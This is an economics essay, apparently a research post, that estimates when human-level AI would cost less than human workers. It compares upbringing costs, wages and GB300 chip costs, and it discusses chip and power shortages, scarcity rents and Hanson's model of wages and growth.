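Economists distinguish between private cost, which is what the decision-maker pays, and social cost, which is what everybody together gives up. Blazar and Boudreaux, who worked on the Maryland estimate, explain in *Congress Debates Childhood by Budget Lines. Children Don't Live That Way* that it combines public spending, family spending and carers' time. Those are social costs of an upbringing, and a future employer pays almost none of them directly. A firm does pay taxes that support schools, but buying one machine instead of hiring one person barely changes those taxes.

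So the firm compares the machine's cost with the wage. It buys the machine at $20 an hour, even though raising the person it replaces cost only $7 an hour, and hires the person if the machine costs $50 an hour. A different estimate of what parents and taxpayers spent would not change either decision.

Moravec could call human beings "inexpensive" because a laboratory in 1998 could hire them after other people had paid to raise and educate them.

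A government planning twenty years ahead might reasonably count the cost of upbringing, since it can still affect how much the country spends on future workers. For adults, that money has already been spent, and replacing them with machines does not recover it. Society's gain from replacing them depends mostly on what they do next. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs $37 an hour with a machine that costs $30. The firm saves $7 an hour whether or not the worker finds another job. If the worker finds one that is just as productive, society gets an extra $37 of work for $30. If the worker finds nothing, society has spent $30 on work that a person was available to do, and gains only the worker's free time.

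If firms could manufacture workers, wages would be much closer to the cost of producing a worker. Hanson described such an economy to Gizmodo, in which the workers are emulated people running on computers. Once firms could make the computers quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job would have to fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two workers to compete for the job. If wages rose above that, somebody would make more copies. Human wages aren't tied to the cost of upbringing in this way, because producing another worker takes about twenty years and parents are not trying to fill vacancies.

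### Twenty years before the first day of work

The delay also makes an upbringing more expensive than the table shows. Someone who raised a child purely as an investment would wait at least eighteen years for any return, while interest built up on everything they had spent. They might, for example, spend $580,000 evenly over eighteen years and recover it over a 40-year career.

| Interest rate | Cost of upbringing per hour of work |
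|---|---|
| none | $7 |
| 3% | $16 |
| 10% | $72 |

At 10%, the rate used earlier for computers, the upbringing costs almost twice the average wage. Even an investor who could take the worker's whole wage, leaving nothing for living costs, would earn less than 7% a year. Whether raising a person is cheaper than hiring one therefore depends on the interest rate, so a forecaster who uses the cost of upbringing as the benchmark has to choose a rate.

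No parent does this calculation, because people do not have children to supply labour. Most of what parents and taxpayers spend on a child supports a whole life, not just paid work, and they would spend much of it even if the child would never have a job. Charging all of it to 83,200 hours of work therefore overstates what those hours cost. No smaller share is obviously correct, which is another reason to prefer the wage when predicting what employers will do.

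### When the choice of yardstick matters

The highest hourly figure in the table of thresholds is about 60 times the lowest. How much this changes a forecast depends on how fast computer performance per dollar improves. A 60-fold improvement takes about ten years at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, and nearly 28 years at 16% a year, the slowest rate AI Impacts considered. Using the value of a statistical life instead of the average wage shifts the forecast by about four years at Epoch AI's rate.

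The estimates of brain-equivalent computing differ by much more. Byrnes's upper bound and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's high figure are about 40 years apart at Epoch AI's rate. For many of these estimates, the choice of human price doesn't affect whether the machine was already cheaper than a person in 2023. At that year's prices, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s cost less than any hourly figure in the table, while one that needed 10^20 FLOP/s cost more than a thousand times the highest. In the cost table in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the 10^20 FLOP/s machine still costs about $300 an hour after computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, which is more than even the hourly figure based on the value of a statistical life. After computing becomes ten thousand times cheaper, it costs $30 an hour or less, which is below the average wage.

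The choice of which price of a human being to use affects the answer only if a human-level machine needs between about 10^15 and 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 10^16, for example, the machine cost $25 an hour in 2023, which was less than the average wage but more than three times the cost of raising a person, excluding interest. Carlsmith's plausible range includes all of these speeds, so anyone who accepts it has to consider which price to use. To predict when a firm will buy the machine, the right price is the wage of the people it would replace, minus the cost of checking its work.

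## What one brain-equivalent machine costs to buy and power

Critics of the cost argument often object that computers use far more energy than brains, or that AI chips cost too much to replace anybody. A forecaster can compare these objections in dollars because electricity and hardware are the two main parts of a machine's hourly cost. At 2026 prices, hardware costs about eleven times as much per hour as electricity.

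### The hourly cost of one chip

Nvidia's GB300 accounted for just over half of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia sells it in racks of 72. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a data page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists each chip's top speed as 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, the share Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for the H100, a GB300 delivers 10^15 useful FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain.

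IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, quotes an estimate of about $5.0 million to buy a rack, or $5.7 million including deployment, which is roughly $79,000 per chip. If the chip runs day and night for five years and the interest rate is 10%, the yearly capital charge is 26.4% of that price. The chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, or 2.12 with its share of the server, networking and cooling.

- Capital: $79,000 × 0.264 / 8,760 hours = $2.38 an hour
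- Electricity: 2.12 kilowatts × $0.10 = $0.21 an hour

The table multiplies these costs by the number of chips that each estimate of the brain's computing requires.

| FLOP/s | Chips | Purchase price | Capital per hour | Electricity per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $790 | $0.024 | $0.002 | $0.026 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $79,000 | $2.38 | $0.21 | $2.60 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $7.9 million | $238 | $21 | $260 |
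| 10^19 | 10,000 | $790 million | $23,800 | $2,100 | $26,000 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | $79 billion | $2.38 million | $212,000 | $2.6 million |

Excluding training, a human-level machine that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s would cost a fourteenth of the average American wage of $37 an hour. The cost would equal the wage at about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s and reach seven times the wage at 10^17. The first row only makes sense if a hundred machines share one chip, since nobody can buy a hundredth of a GB300.

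The rack price is uncertain. IntuitionLabs also cites an estimate of $3 million to $4 million, which would lower the figures in the capital column by a sixth to a third. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of owning the chip, including electricity, at $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company that buys in volume. Renting one at retail costs about $5.00 an hour.

The table's prices also cover only arithmetic. In 2015, AI Impacts priced the brain's communication, measured by how fast a computer can follow links between pieces of data. Hardware that matched the brain on this measure cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, while hardware that matched the lowest estimate of the brain's arithmetic cost $2 an hour. If communication had become ten times cheaper every four years, as AI Impacts expected, it would have cost between $8 and $300 an hour by 2026. If moving data is the bottleneck, the table's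 low figures may be too low.

### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. An older Epoch AI analysis found that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or grew about 39% a year.

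Part of the gain in speed comes from using shorter numbers. Arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster but less precise, because a four-bit number can take only 16 values, while a 16-bit number can take 65,536. The GB300 does twice as many operations a second with eight-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and six times as many with four-bit ones. At 40% of top speed, 10^15 FLOP/s costs $2.60 an hour with 16 bits, $1.30 with eight and 43 cents with four. Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying each chip's operations by the length of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain.

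The dates that follow from the pessimists' prices depend on how many bits the machine uses for each number. Those dates assume that 10^15 useful FLOP/s cost $2.50 an hour in 2023, which would have fallen to about 76 cents by 2026 if computation per dollar grew 49% a year. A GB300 provides that much computation for less than 76 cents an hour with four-bit numbers, but for more with longer ones. The dates would be a little over a year later if a human-level machine needs eight-bit arithmetic, and about three years later if it needs 16-bit arithmetic.

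The starting price was also too low. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* reports that the cheapest H100 at a cloud company cost $4.76 an hour in May 2023, and its own $2.50 figure was an optimistic one for very large operations. A GB300 rents for about the same as that H100 did and is 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. By that comparison, the amount of computing a dollar rents grew by roughly 30% a year, well below Epoch AI's rate for chip purchases. Grace's forecast that prices would fall tenfold every four years was close in 2023 but has become less accurate. It implies a price of less than $2 an hour for 10^16 FLOP/s in 2026, but that much computing costs about $4 an hour on a GB300, even with four-bit numbers.

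Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, continues the move to shorter numbers. Each Rubin chip does 60% more 16-bit operations a second than a GB300 and 3.5 times as many eight-bit ones, according to Nvidia's specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Vera Rubin* estimates that a rack of 72 costs $7.8 million to build, 56% more than IntuitionLabs' purchase price for a GB300 rack. If buyers pay no more than that, the cost per operation will hardly fall for 16-bit computing but will fall by more than half for eight-bit. Any profit Nvidia adds would reduce these savings.

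### Twenty watts and two kilowatts

A GB300 uses as much power as 70 brains, or about 106 with its share of the server and cooling. But electricity is cheap compared with labour. Byrnes gave the example of a machine that draws 20 kilowatts, a thousand times a brain's power, and uses $2 of electricity an hour. He first wrote that hardly anyone would mind if a machine used 10,000 times a brain's power. He lowered the factor after a reader pointed out that 200 kilowatts costs $18 an hour even at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was more than the minimum wage where Byrnes lived.

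Both compared the machine with low-paid work. At the average wage of $37 an hour, a machine could draw 370 kilowatts, or 18,500 times a brain's power, before its electricity cost as much as the worker. At a GB300's efficiency, 370 kilowatts supports about 1.7 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s. The machine's total cost reaches $37 an hour at 1.4 × 10^16 useful FLOP/s, so the hardware makes it too expensive long before the electricity does.

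Allyn-Feuer and Sanders nevertheless considered energy a harder problem than manufacturing. They started with an H100, which uses 700 watts at full load. They doubled this for the other electronics in the server, doubled it again for cooling, and halved it because the chip would run at half its maximum power on average. That gave 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. A machine running at 10^21 FLOP/s would need a million H100s at 10^15 useful FLOP/s each, and its electricity would cost about $100,000 an hour.

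Their estimate of the electricity cost is 50,000 times Byrnes's, even though they assumed cheaper electricity, because they thought the machine needs far more computing. By their figures, Byrnes's 20 kilowatts would power 14 H100s, which supply 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1/70,000 of what they thought necessary. With Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, their method would give an electricity cost of one cent an hour.

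The same disagreement determines how inefficient chips seem compared with the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 FLOP/s, the share of a GB300 needed to match it uses 21 watts, so the chip is already about as efficient as the brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is about a hundred times more efficient than the chip, and at 10^21, about a hundred million times. So a forecaster can't use the brain's low power consumption as a separate argument against cheap AI without first deciding how much computing the brain does.

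Changes in the price of electricity matter less. If a data centre's electricity price doubled from 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GB300 would cost only 8% more per hour. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that wholesale electricity in parts of the eastern and central United States cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky also finds that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, and expects that companies that can pay for the chips can also pay for the power.

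The energy objection is more serious for future hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that electricity made up only about 10% of the cost of an A100, the chip before the H100. If chips became a hundred times cheaper to make without becoming more efficient, electricity would be most of the cost. At a GB300's efficiency, a machine that needs 10^17 FLOP/s would use $21 of electricity an hour even if the chips were free, and one that needs 10^19 would use $2,100. How soon this matters depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose computing per dollar of hardware grows 49% a year for ten years. If computing per watt grows 40% a year, electricity rises from 8% of the total cost to about 14%. If computing per watt doesn't grow, electricity reaches 83%.

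### How much more efficient chips can get

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in computing per watt at roughly 40% a year. The older Epoch AI analysis found a doubling every three years for AI chips, or 26% a year. Nvidia's recent chips have improved more slowly than either rate when compared at the same numerical precision. The H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 operations a second per watt at 16-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The GB300, which reached buyers more than two years later, does about 1.8 × 10^12, a total gain of 28%.

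Efficiency had improved more in earlier generations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that Nvidia's systems became 2.7 times as efficient from the V100 to the A100, and 1.8 times as efficient from the A100 to the H100. Much of the improvement since then comes from computing with shorter numbers. With four-bit numbers, a GB300 does about 1.1 × 10^13 operations a second per watt.

Chips are still far from the physical limit on efficiency. Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to set a ceiling on the brain's computation, limits a watt to erasing about 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second at body temperature. If each 16-bit operation erased only 16 bits, a chip at that limit would be about 12 million times as efficient as a GB300. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would take nearly 50 years to get there. Real circuits erase many more bits per operation, so chips built the usual way would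 stop improving well before that.

Transistors, which use a voltage to turn a current on and off, have a closer limit. At room temperature, reducing the current tenfold takes a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts. If the current must be 10,000 times weaker when the transistor is off, the change must be at least 240 millivolts. The energy used each time a transistor switches rises with the square of the voltage, so a minimum voltage also sets a minimum energy.

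Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw three ways around this. Engineers could cool the chips almost to absolute zero, which would be very expensive. They could make transistors so precisely that the off current would not need to be so weak, but that would save only a little energy and would raise manufacturing costs. Or they could replace the transistor, though researchers working on replacements were then aiming for roughly a twofold improvement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that transistors would become 100,000 times as energy-efficient within 20 years at well below 1%.

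They were more hopeful about using fewer transistors for each operation. An H100 has about 80,000 transistors per 16-bit operation per clock cycle, which suggests that designers could do better. A 50% improvement every three years would compound to about sevenfold in 15 years. Running chips more slowly could save another factor of two or more, but the owner would need more chips to do the same work. Cheaper electricity would not close the gap either, because even if fusion power cost nothing to generate, data centres would still have to pay for the power lines that deliver it.

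For these reasons, they were more than 99% sure that if human-level AI is cheap by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computing than they estimated for the brain. Their analysis of transistors is persuasive, but it makes cheap AI unlikely only if one accepts that estimate. A machine that needs 10^15 FLOP/s already uses only 21 cents of electricity an hour, with no further gain in efficiency required.

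### Depreciation, interest and idle time

The annual capital cost depends on how long the hardware earns money. Depreciation is the value equipment loses as it wears out or as better equipment appears. For a $5.7 million rack, it is $950,000 a year if the owner expects the rack to last six years, and $2.85 million a year if the owner expects it to last two.

Idle time also raises the cost, because interest and depreciation continue when the chip has no work. The 40% in the speed calculation allows only for capacity wasted while the chip is working. The table gives the cost of each hour of useful work at 10^15 FLOP/s, with 10% interest, and assumes that idle chips use no electricity.

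| Working life | Cost per hour if always busy | Cost per hour if idle half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.42 | $10.63 |
| 3 years | $3.85 | $7.48 |
| 5 years | $2.60 | $4.98 |
| 6 years | $2.29 | $4.36 |

The highest cost in the table is about 4.6 times the lowest. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, that difference moves a forecast by less than four years. The difference is far smaller than the disagreement about the brain's computing power, but much larger than the effect of any likely change in electricity prices.

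CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* compares data centres to factories and refineries, which run day and night to earn as much as possible on the money invested in them. A cloud company can keep its chips busy by renting them to many customers. A firm with only enough work to keep a GB300 busy half the time would pay $4.98 per hour of use to own it for five years, almost the same as the $5.00 retail rent. If the chip would be idle more than half the time, renting is cheaper.

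Interest has a smaller effect. A chip that lasts five years has a capital cost of $2.38 an hour at 10% interest and $1.81 without interest. But investors may want more than 10%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that cloud companies that sign five-year contracts with AI laboratories usually lock in returns in the teens. At 15%, the capital cost is $2.70 an hour.

The purchase price also includes the chip designer's profit, which can be large when the designer is Nvidia. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use and pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays for it, gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The two designs differ, so Nvidia's profit doesn't explain the whole gap. But Google may be able to run a human-level system profitably before a company that has to buy chips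 from Nvidia.

Anyone who rents also pays the cloud company's profit. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an H100 cost its owner at least $1 an hour, when the cheapest rent they found was $4.76. By October 2026, H100 rents ranged from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, according to updated figures in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The choice of supplier can therefore change a forecaster's cost estimate for the same machine more than fourfold.

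Buildings add less to the cost than the chips do. IntuitionLabs quotes an estimate of $240,000 to $410,000 a year for running a GB300 rack. Electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, accounts for about $134,000 of this. The rest, which has to cover things like space and maintenance, comes to 17 to 44 cents an hour per chip.

Cooling raises costs mainly by using electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at peak load uses 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips do. Other parts of the servers add 53% to the chips' power use, networking and similar equipment adds 14% to that total, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the new total. At that ratio, a GB300 would need 3.4 kilowatts instead of SemiAnalysis's 2.12, and its electricity would cost 34 cents an hour. Epoch AI based the ratio on an earlier Blackwell system, so it may be too high for the GB300.

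### How long AI chips keep their value

An owner can keep using a chip after a better one appears. An H100 that draws 1.4 kilowatts uses 14 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If its rent fell by nine-tenths, from $2.35 an hour to about 24 cents, the rent would still cover the electricity, though perhaps not the space. But the owner also has to recover the purchase price, which is difficult if rents fall quickly.

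The calculations so far assume that a chip earns the same amount every year. If new chips instead give 49% more computing per dollar each year, and competition lowers the rent of old chips to match, the rent on a GB300 falls by about a third each year. To recover $79,000 in five years with 10% interest, its owner would then have to earn $4.23 an hour in the first year instead of $2.38, plus the cost of electricity in either case. Keeping the chip for a sixth year would lower the first-year figure only to $4.09, because the chip would earn so little by then. A forecaster who expects computing to get cheaper quickly should therefore expect the first buyers to pay much more per hour than the five-year average suggests.

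Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected something like this to happen to the H100. Blackwell chips did the same work more cheaply, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies that spread the cost of their chips over six years. SemiAnalysis argues that the critics were wrong. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and others signed up for H100s until 2028. In August 2026, IntuitionLabs reported a price of $31,000 for a new H100, slightly more than the $30,000 that Epoch AI gives for 2023.

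An eight-chip H100 system cost about $349,000 at launch, or $43,600 per chip. At $1.70 an hour, a chip rented around the clock takes 2.9 years to earn back its price, before running costs and interest. The rise in rents to $2.35 shortens that to 2.1 years.

The investor Tunguz (2026) draws a different conclusion from the rents of two newer chips. In November 2025, a B200, from the Blackwell generation, rented for 28 cents an hour more than an H200, an improved H100. By late April 2026 the gap had grown to $1.80, which he takes as a sign that older chips lose value when new AI models need newer designs. But the B200's rent more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 to $4.95, so the gap could have widened without the H200 earning its owner any less. The owner's costs depend on the old chip's own rent, not on how it compares with a new chip's.

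Rental prices for a wider range of chips support both sides. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 22% a year. So even chips at least six years old were still offered for well above the cost of their electricity. But these are advertised prices, the mix of chips changes from month to month, and chips that nobody wants any more drop out of the list.

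SemiAnalysis has the better evidence about 2026, but demand for chips exceeded supply that year. The H100's rental price rose because customers could not get enough newer chips, and it could fall just as quickly once they can. The H100 had also been on the market for less than four years, so a six-year life was still untested. For forecasts beyond the shortage, a life of three to five years is a safer assumption, and it puts the cost of 10^15 FLOP/s at $2.60 to $3.85 an hour.

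## What happens to the price when millions of machines are needed

The costs given so far are for a single machine. An employer can buy or rent one GB300 without affecting its price. If every employer wanted one, they would compete for a limited supply of chips, memory and electric power, and the price would rise. So even if one machine costs less than one person, a workforce of machines may cost more than the people it would replace, at least until factories and power stations can meet the demand.

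### How many people a data centre could replace

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. By November 2026, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

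The 946 megawatts cover the computing hardware but not its cooling. A server with eight H100s draws up to 11.3 kilowatts, or about 1.4 per chip, so that much power could run

946,000 kilowatts / 1.4 kilowatts = about 676,000 chips.

An H100 running at half its top speed on eight-bit numbers does about 10^15 useful FLOP/s. If that is enough to match a brain, 946 megawatts can power 676,000 artificial people at once. If matching a brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s, the same power supports about two-thirds of one artificial person.

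Colossus 2 has newer chips, which do more work per watt. Epoch AI expected it to reach the computing power of 1.1 million H100s by July 2026, roughly enough to match one person if that takes 10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their top speeds on eight-bit numbers.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. In July 2026 the *New York Times*, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), cited Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres and expected the number to double roughly every nine months. In the table, each of these chips counts as one H100.

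| FLOP/s per person | People on 676,000 chips | People on 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 676,000 | 20 million |
| 10^16 | 67,600 | 2 million |
| 10^17 | 6,760 | 200,000 |
| 10^19 | 68 | 2,000 |
| 10^21 | less than 1 | 20 |

With 16-bit numbers, every count would be about 60% lower. But a machine that runs day and night works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. Even with those extra hours, at 10^15 FLOP/s the world's AI chips could replace only about 84 million workers, or less than 2% of the world's 5 billion workers. No single company could use all of those chips. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

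Memory requirements could lower these numbers a great deal. The reader of Byrnes's post who imagined a brain-sized network estimated that it would need 17 H100s for the arithmetic but 850 to store it. If every artificial worker needed its own network, 20 million H100s could run only about 23,500 workers. But if the workers are copies of one model, they can share a stored network, and 850 chips can do the arithmetic for 50 of them at once. The total would then be about 1.2 million workers, though each copy also needs some memory for the job it is doing.

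That extra memory matters for today's language models too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, uses an Epoch AI index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks by itself. The index assumes that the chip already holds 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in memory for each request. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 can serve eight times as many such requests as an H200. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold, while its eight-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. The number of artificial workers could therefore grow faster than the growth in computing alone suggests. But the index is calculated from chip specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it with one model, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted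 output. The next step, from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, should bring a smaller gain of 2.2 times.

### From 100,000 wafers to a billion

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 46% chance that the world would make enough chips and electricity by 2043, assuming a machine already costs less than $25 an hour to run. They imagined machines doing a tenth of the world's paid work, or about a trillion hours a year. That would take about 250 million machines if each were busy half the time.

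They assumed that each machine would need 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s, far less than their estimate for the brain, and that chips would be 100 times as fast as an H100 for the same power. Chipmakers get about 50 large AI chips from each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. On these assumptions, running the workforce would take 300,000 to 30 million wafers, and training it could take 20,000 to a billion.

Because they were so unsure of the requirement, they gave equal odds to seven cases and guessed the chance of success in each.

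| Wafers needed | Power needed (gigawatts) | Chance of enough wafers | Chance of enough power | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

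The last column averages 46%. In six of the seven cases the answer is close to yes or no, so the average mostly reflects uncertainty about how much computing the machines will need. If each one needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough, running all 250 million would take about 50,000 wafers. That number falls in the easiest case, provided training doesn't need many more wafers.

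The harder cases are hard because new chip factories take three to five years to build. In 2022 the world made about 2 million wafers of the most advanced kind, and Nvidia's AI chips used about 20,000 of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia's production could in theory grow a hundredfold by taking capacity away from phones and laptops. Further growth would require new factories. A customer can rent ten chips from a cloud company in seconds but may wait months or years for 100,000, and an order for 10 million probably needs a new factory.

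Their example of such a delay is the chip shortage that began in 2020. In 2021, carmakers built about 11 million fewer vehicles because of it and lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue. Cars use only about a tenth of the world's semiconductors, mostly less advanced ones, yet chipmakers could not meet the demand within three years. Making advanced chips also requires a bus-sized machine that prints circuits with ultraviolet light. Each machine costs about $200 million, and by late 2022 the only company that makes them had built around 150.

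The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At 10^16 FLOP/s per worker, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's AI workforce would need about 2 billion H100s, a hundred times the stock in July 2026. If the stock doubled every nine months, the world would have that many by about 2031. At 10^18 FLOP/s per worker, it would take until about 2036, still well before 2043. Unless the growth soon stops, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's odds for the middle cases look too low.

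### Paying for the growth

There are good reasons to expect growth in spending to slow. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Their spending equalled 2.3% of US output over the first nine months of the year, and analysts expect it to be well over $1 trillion in 2027. All of these companies except Microsoft were already spending more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in, so they needed outside money.

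If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 49% a year, doubling the stock of computing every nine months requires spending to grow by about 70% a year. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $8 trillion in 2031, more than a quarter of US output in 2026. Investors could not keep that up for long unless AI earned enormous sums or made the whole economy much larger.

Supplying the electricity would be as difficult. Colossus 2 needs about 0.86 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so 2 billion of them would draw about 1,700 gigawatts. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts on average. If chips became 40% more efficient every year for five years, the requirement would fall to about 320 gigawatts. That is still about 140 times the planned capacity of Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest that Epoch AI tracks.

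Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data-centre projects above 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The developers of the largest, which need several gigawatts each, intend to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. They would avoid the wait for a grid connection but would still have to wait for power stations to be built. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that construction takes about four years for plants that burn fuel and two for wind and solar, which don't run all the time. They estimate about a decade for nuclear plants, including planning and approval. Voters may add to the delay, since many candidates in the US elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres.

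Memory was also scarce in 2026, and its makers need years to build a factory too. Meanwhile, Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

### A rent that follows the wage

Suppose a GB300 can do the work of somebody who earns $50 an hour. It costs about $2.60 an hour to own and power, and an employer who rents it for $5 saves $45. Other employers want the same saving, so they offer $10, then $20, and keep bidding until the rent is close to $50. This is a scarcity price, which stays far above the cost of production because nobody can make enough chips. The employer saves almost nothing, and the chip's owner keeps the difference between the rent and the $2.60.

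Since some work is worth more than $50 an hour and some less, the rent depends on how many machines there are. Owners rent them first to whoever has the most valuable work. With n machines, the rent R is

R = the larger of c and V(n)

where c is the hourly cost of producing and running a machine, and V(n) is the hourly value of the least valuable job that the n machines do. As factories turn out more machines, V(n) falls, and the rent falls with it until it reaches c.

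Suppose an economy has 10 million jobs worth $100 an hour, 40 million worth $50 and 100 million worth $20, and each machine replaces 4.2 full-time workers.

| Machines | Jobs they can do | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 8.4 million | about $100 |
| 10 million | 42 million | about $50 |
| 30 million | 126 million | about $20 |
| 40 million | all 150 million | $2.60 |

As machines move into lower-paid jobs, their rent falls with the wage, then drops abruptly when there are more machines than work for them. In a real economy the fall would be smoother, because displaced workers would accept lower wages and employers would find new uses for cheap machines.

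The purchase price of chips would rise too. At $50 an hour, a GB300 would earn back its $79,000 price in 66 days. Nvidia could charge far more for it, perhaps close to the roughly $1 million that a machine replacing $50-an-hour labour is worth. Nvidia's suppliers could also charge more, especially those whose output is hardest to expand. These profits would pay for new factories, but they would still take years to build.

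The market price of computing can therefore mislead forecasters. Someone who looked only at rents would find that machines cost about as much as people and might conclude that they had just reached the price threshold, although the cost of producing them had fallen below it years before. The shortage would not stop developers from building the first human-level machine, and they would have more reason to build it because it could rent for a person's full wage. But the shortage would delay the date when machines are cheap enough to do most people's work.

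Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the 2026 chip shortage as continuing. The shortage has been mild, since H100 rents have risen only to a few dollars an hour. Employers would bid much more if each chip could do a professional's whole job.

### Hanson's model of wages and growth

So far the value of each job has stayed fixed while machines took over. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, asked how wages themselves would change. His simplest model has one equation for output:

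Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Ordinary computers complement workers by making them more productive. But L includes people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them, so those machines compete with people directly.

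While intelligent machines are too expensive, nobody makes them, and all labour is human. The wage is then α × Y / H, where H is the amount of human labour, so it rises with output per person. Once intelligent machines are worth making, a person can't earn more than the rent on a computer that does the same work. Hanson calculated that rent as

rent = price of the computer × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall)

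For a $79,000 GB300, with 10% interest and prices falling at the rate Epoch AI measured, the formula gives a rent of about $4.50 an hour, which covers interest and depreciation. If computer prices keep falling steadily, the rent falls too, and the wage falls with it. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, in which case a wage of $40 an hour would fall to $20 after two years and $10 after four.

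Total output would meanwhile grow much faster. Let a be the yearly growth of general technology, n the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The growth rate of output is

- before intelligent machines: (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)
- with intelligent machines: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson used 1% for a, 1.5% for n and 34.7% for p, the continuous rate at which prices halve in two years. His exponents were 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year and the second gives 45%, so the economy doubles in about 18 months instead of 16 years. The difference comes almost entirely from labour, because machine labour can grow as fast as falling prices allow, while human labour grows only as fast as the population.

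People who owned a constant share of the capital could therefore become richer even as their wages collapsed. People with only a wage might not earn enough to live on.

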